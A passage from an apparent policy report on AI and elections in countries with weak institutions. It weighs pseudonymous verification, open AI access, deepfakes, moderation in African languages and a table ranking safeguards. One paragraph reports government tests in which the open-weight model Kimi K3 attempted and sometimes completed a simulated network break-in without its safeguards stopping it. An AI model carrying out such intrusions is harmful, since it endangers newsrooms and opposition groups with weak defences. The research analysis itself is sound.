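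Technical safeguards can be misused too. Requiring every social media user to prove their identity would make fake accounts harder to run but also let the government identify its critics. Schroeder and colleagues cite evidence that opponents of Egypt's government used accounts without personal information to reduce the risk of reprisals. They recommend letting people prove they are real while keeping a pseudonym. This approach protects critics only as long as the government can't force the company that checked their identity to reveal it.

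### Would wider access to AI help?

Giving everyone access to AI might reduce the danger of a few people controlling it. Heinmaa and Schaible (2025), in *Safeguarding Democracy*, a study of seven countries including Pakistan and Ghana, give several reasons for hope. AI makes it cheaper to reach a large audience, which helps new parties and those with little money. It can also translate their messages and help them campaign in very repressive places. People resisting repression have already used it. After Venezuela's 2024 election, for example, journalists had AI-generated presenters read the news so that no reporter had to appear on camera.

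Cheap AI could also help people check official results. According to EconoTimes, Yiaga Africa awarded 13 million naira to the developers of a proposed tool for verifying election observers' reports. If such a tool ran on an open-weight model, no foreign government could switch it off the way the American directive switched off Anthropic's models.

However, people who want to deceive or attack can use the same tools. A Malaysian consumer group warned in The Star's *Election deepfakes now 'dangerously accessible', says cyber consumer group* (2026) that a smartphone and a 15-second audio clip are enough to make a convincing fake video of a candidate. In Mali, every side in the war already has supporters who use AI.

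Open-weight models can also help people break into computers. Woodward and Rogoyski describe British and American government tests of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated break-in to a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest closed models, tested with some of their safeguards off, succeeded six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the break-in. The simulated network had weak defences, as many small newspapers and opposition parties do.

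AI works poorly in many African languages, which hampers both propagandists and the people trying to stop them, though it may hamper moderators more. Propagandists can switch to a language such as English or French or work with local speakers, as Schroeder and colleagues point out, but moderators have to understand whatever language the threat is in. CIVICUS reports that crudely edited attacks on women in Namibia, of a kind that can be made without AI, exposed weak moderation in local languages.

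A free model may also be politically biased. Schroeder and colleagues cite research by Waight and colleagues (2026), who found Chinese state-coordinated media in the text used to train language models. Further training on this material made open-weight models more favourable to China's institutions and leaders. A newsroom that used such a model to check claims about a Chinese camera contract might not notice the bias.

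Most of this evidence concerns what AI can do, and neither side can point to much effect on actual elections. Heinmaa and Schaible concluded in 2025 that generative AI had not yet had a serious impact on campaigning. Wider access to AI is a poor substitute for transparency, because it probably helps watchdogs most where they can already obtain official records. A propagandist can invent a massacre without any records, but a journalist with an excellent model still can't audit a voter roll that the government keeps secret.

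### Which safeguards survive weak institutions?

The table ranks the safeguards from least to most reliant on the missing domestic institutions. It leaves out wider access to AI, which strengthens both sides.

| Safeguard | What it needs inside the country | What happened where people tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls and sanctions | Nothing | Sandvine left 32 non-democratic countries, but other suppliers can replace it |
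| Suppliers' refusals and withdrawal | Nothing | Pakistan's firewall continued with a new supplier |
| Independent counting | Paper results that witnesses can obtain | Exposed a false result in Venezuela, but did not enforce the real one |
| Fact-checking and observers | Some freedom to travel and publish | Corrected many false claims in Bangladesh, with no measured effect on votes |
| Published criteria and individual notice | An agency that complies, or a court that compels it | Revealed the skew in West Bengal, but protected few voters |
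| Outside audits | Access to the system and someone willing to act on the findings | Helped to end Amsterdam's biased welfare software |
| Appeals before the vote | Independent judges with enough time | Restored very few voters in time in West Bengal |
| Deepfake laws | Police and courts that treat the government and its critics alike | Led to arrests of people accused of mocking or embarrassing officials |

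Safeguards near the top are the easiest to use against a hostile government, but they can't put a voter back on the roll, which appeals can do if judges hear them in time. Independent counting best combines ease of use with effectiveness, because it needs little official cooperation and produces evidence that anyone can check. Where a government still allows party witnesses into polling stations, the best place to start would probably be training them and giving them a way to copy and publish the result sheets.
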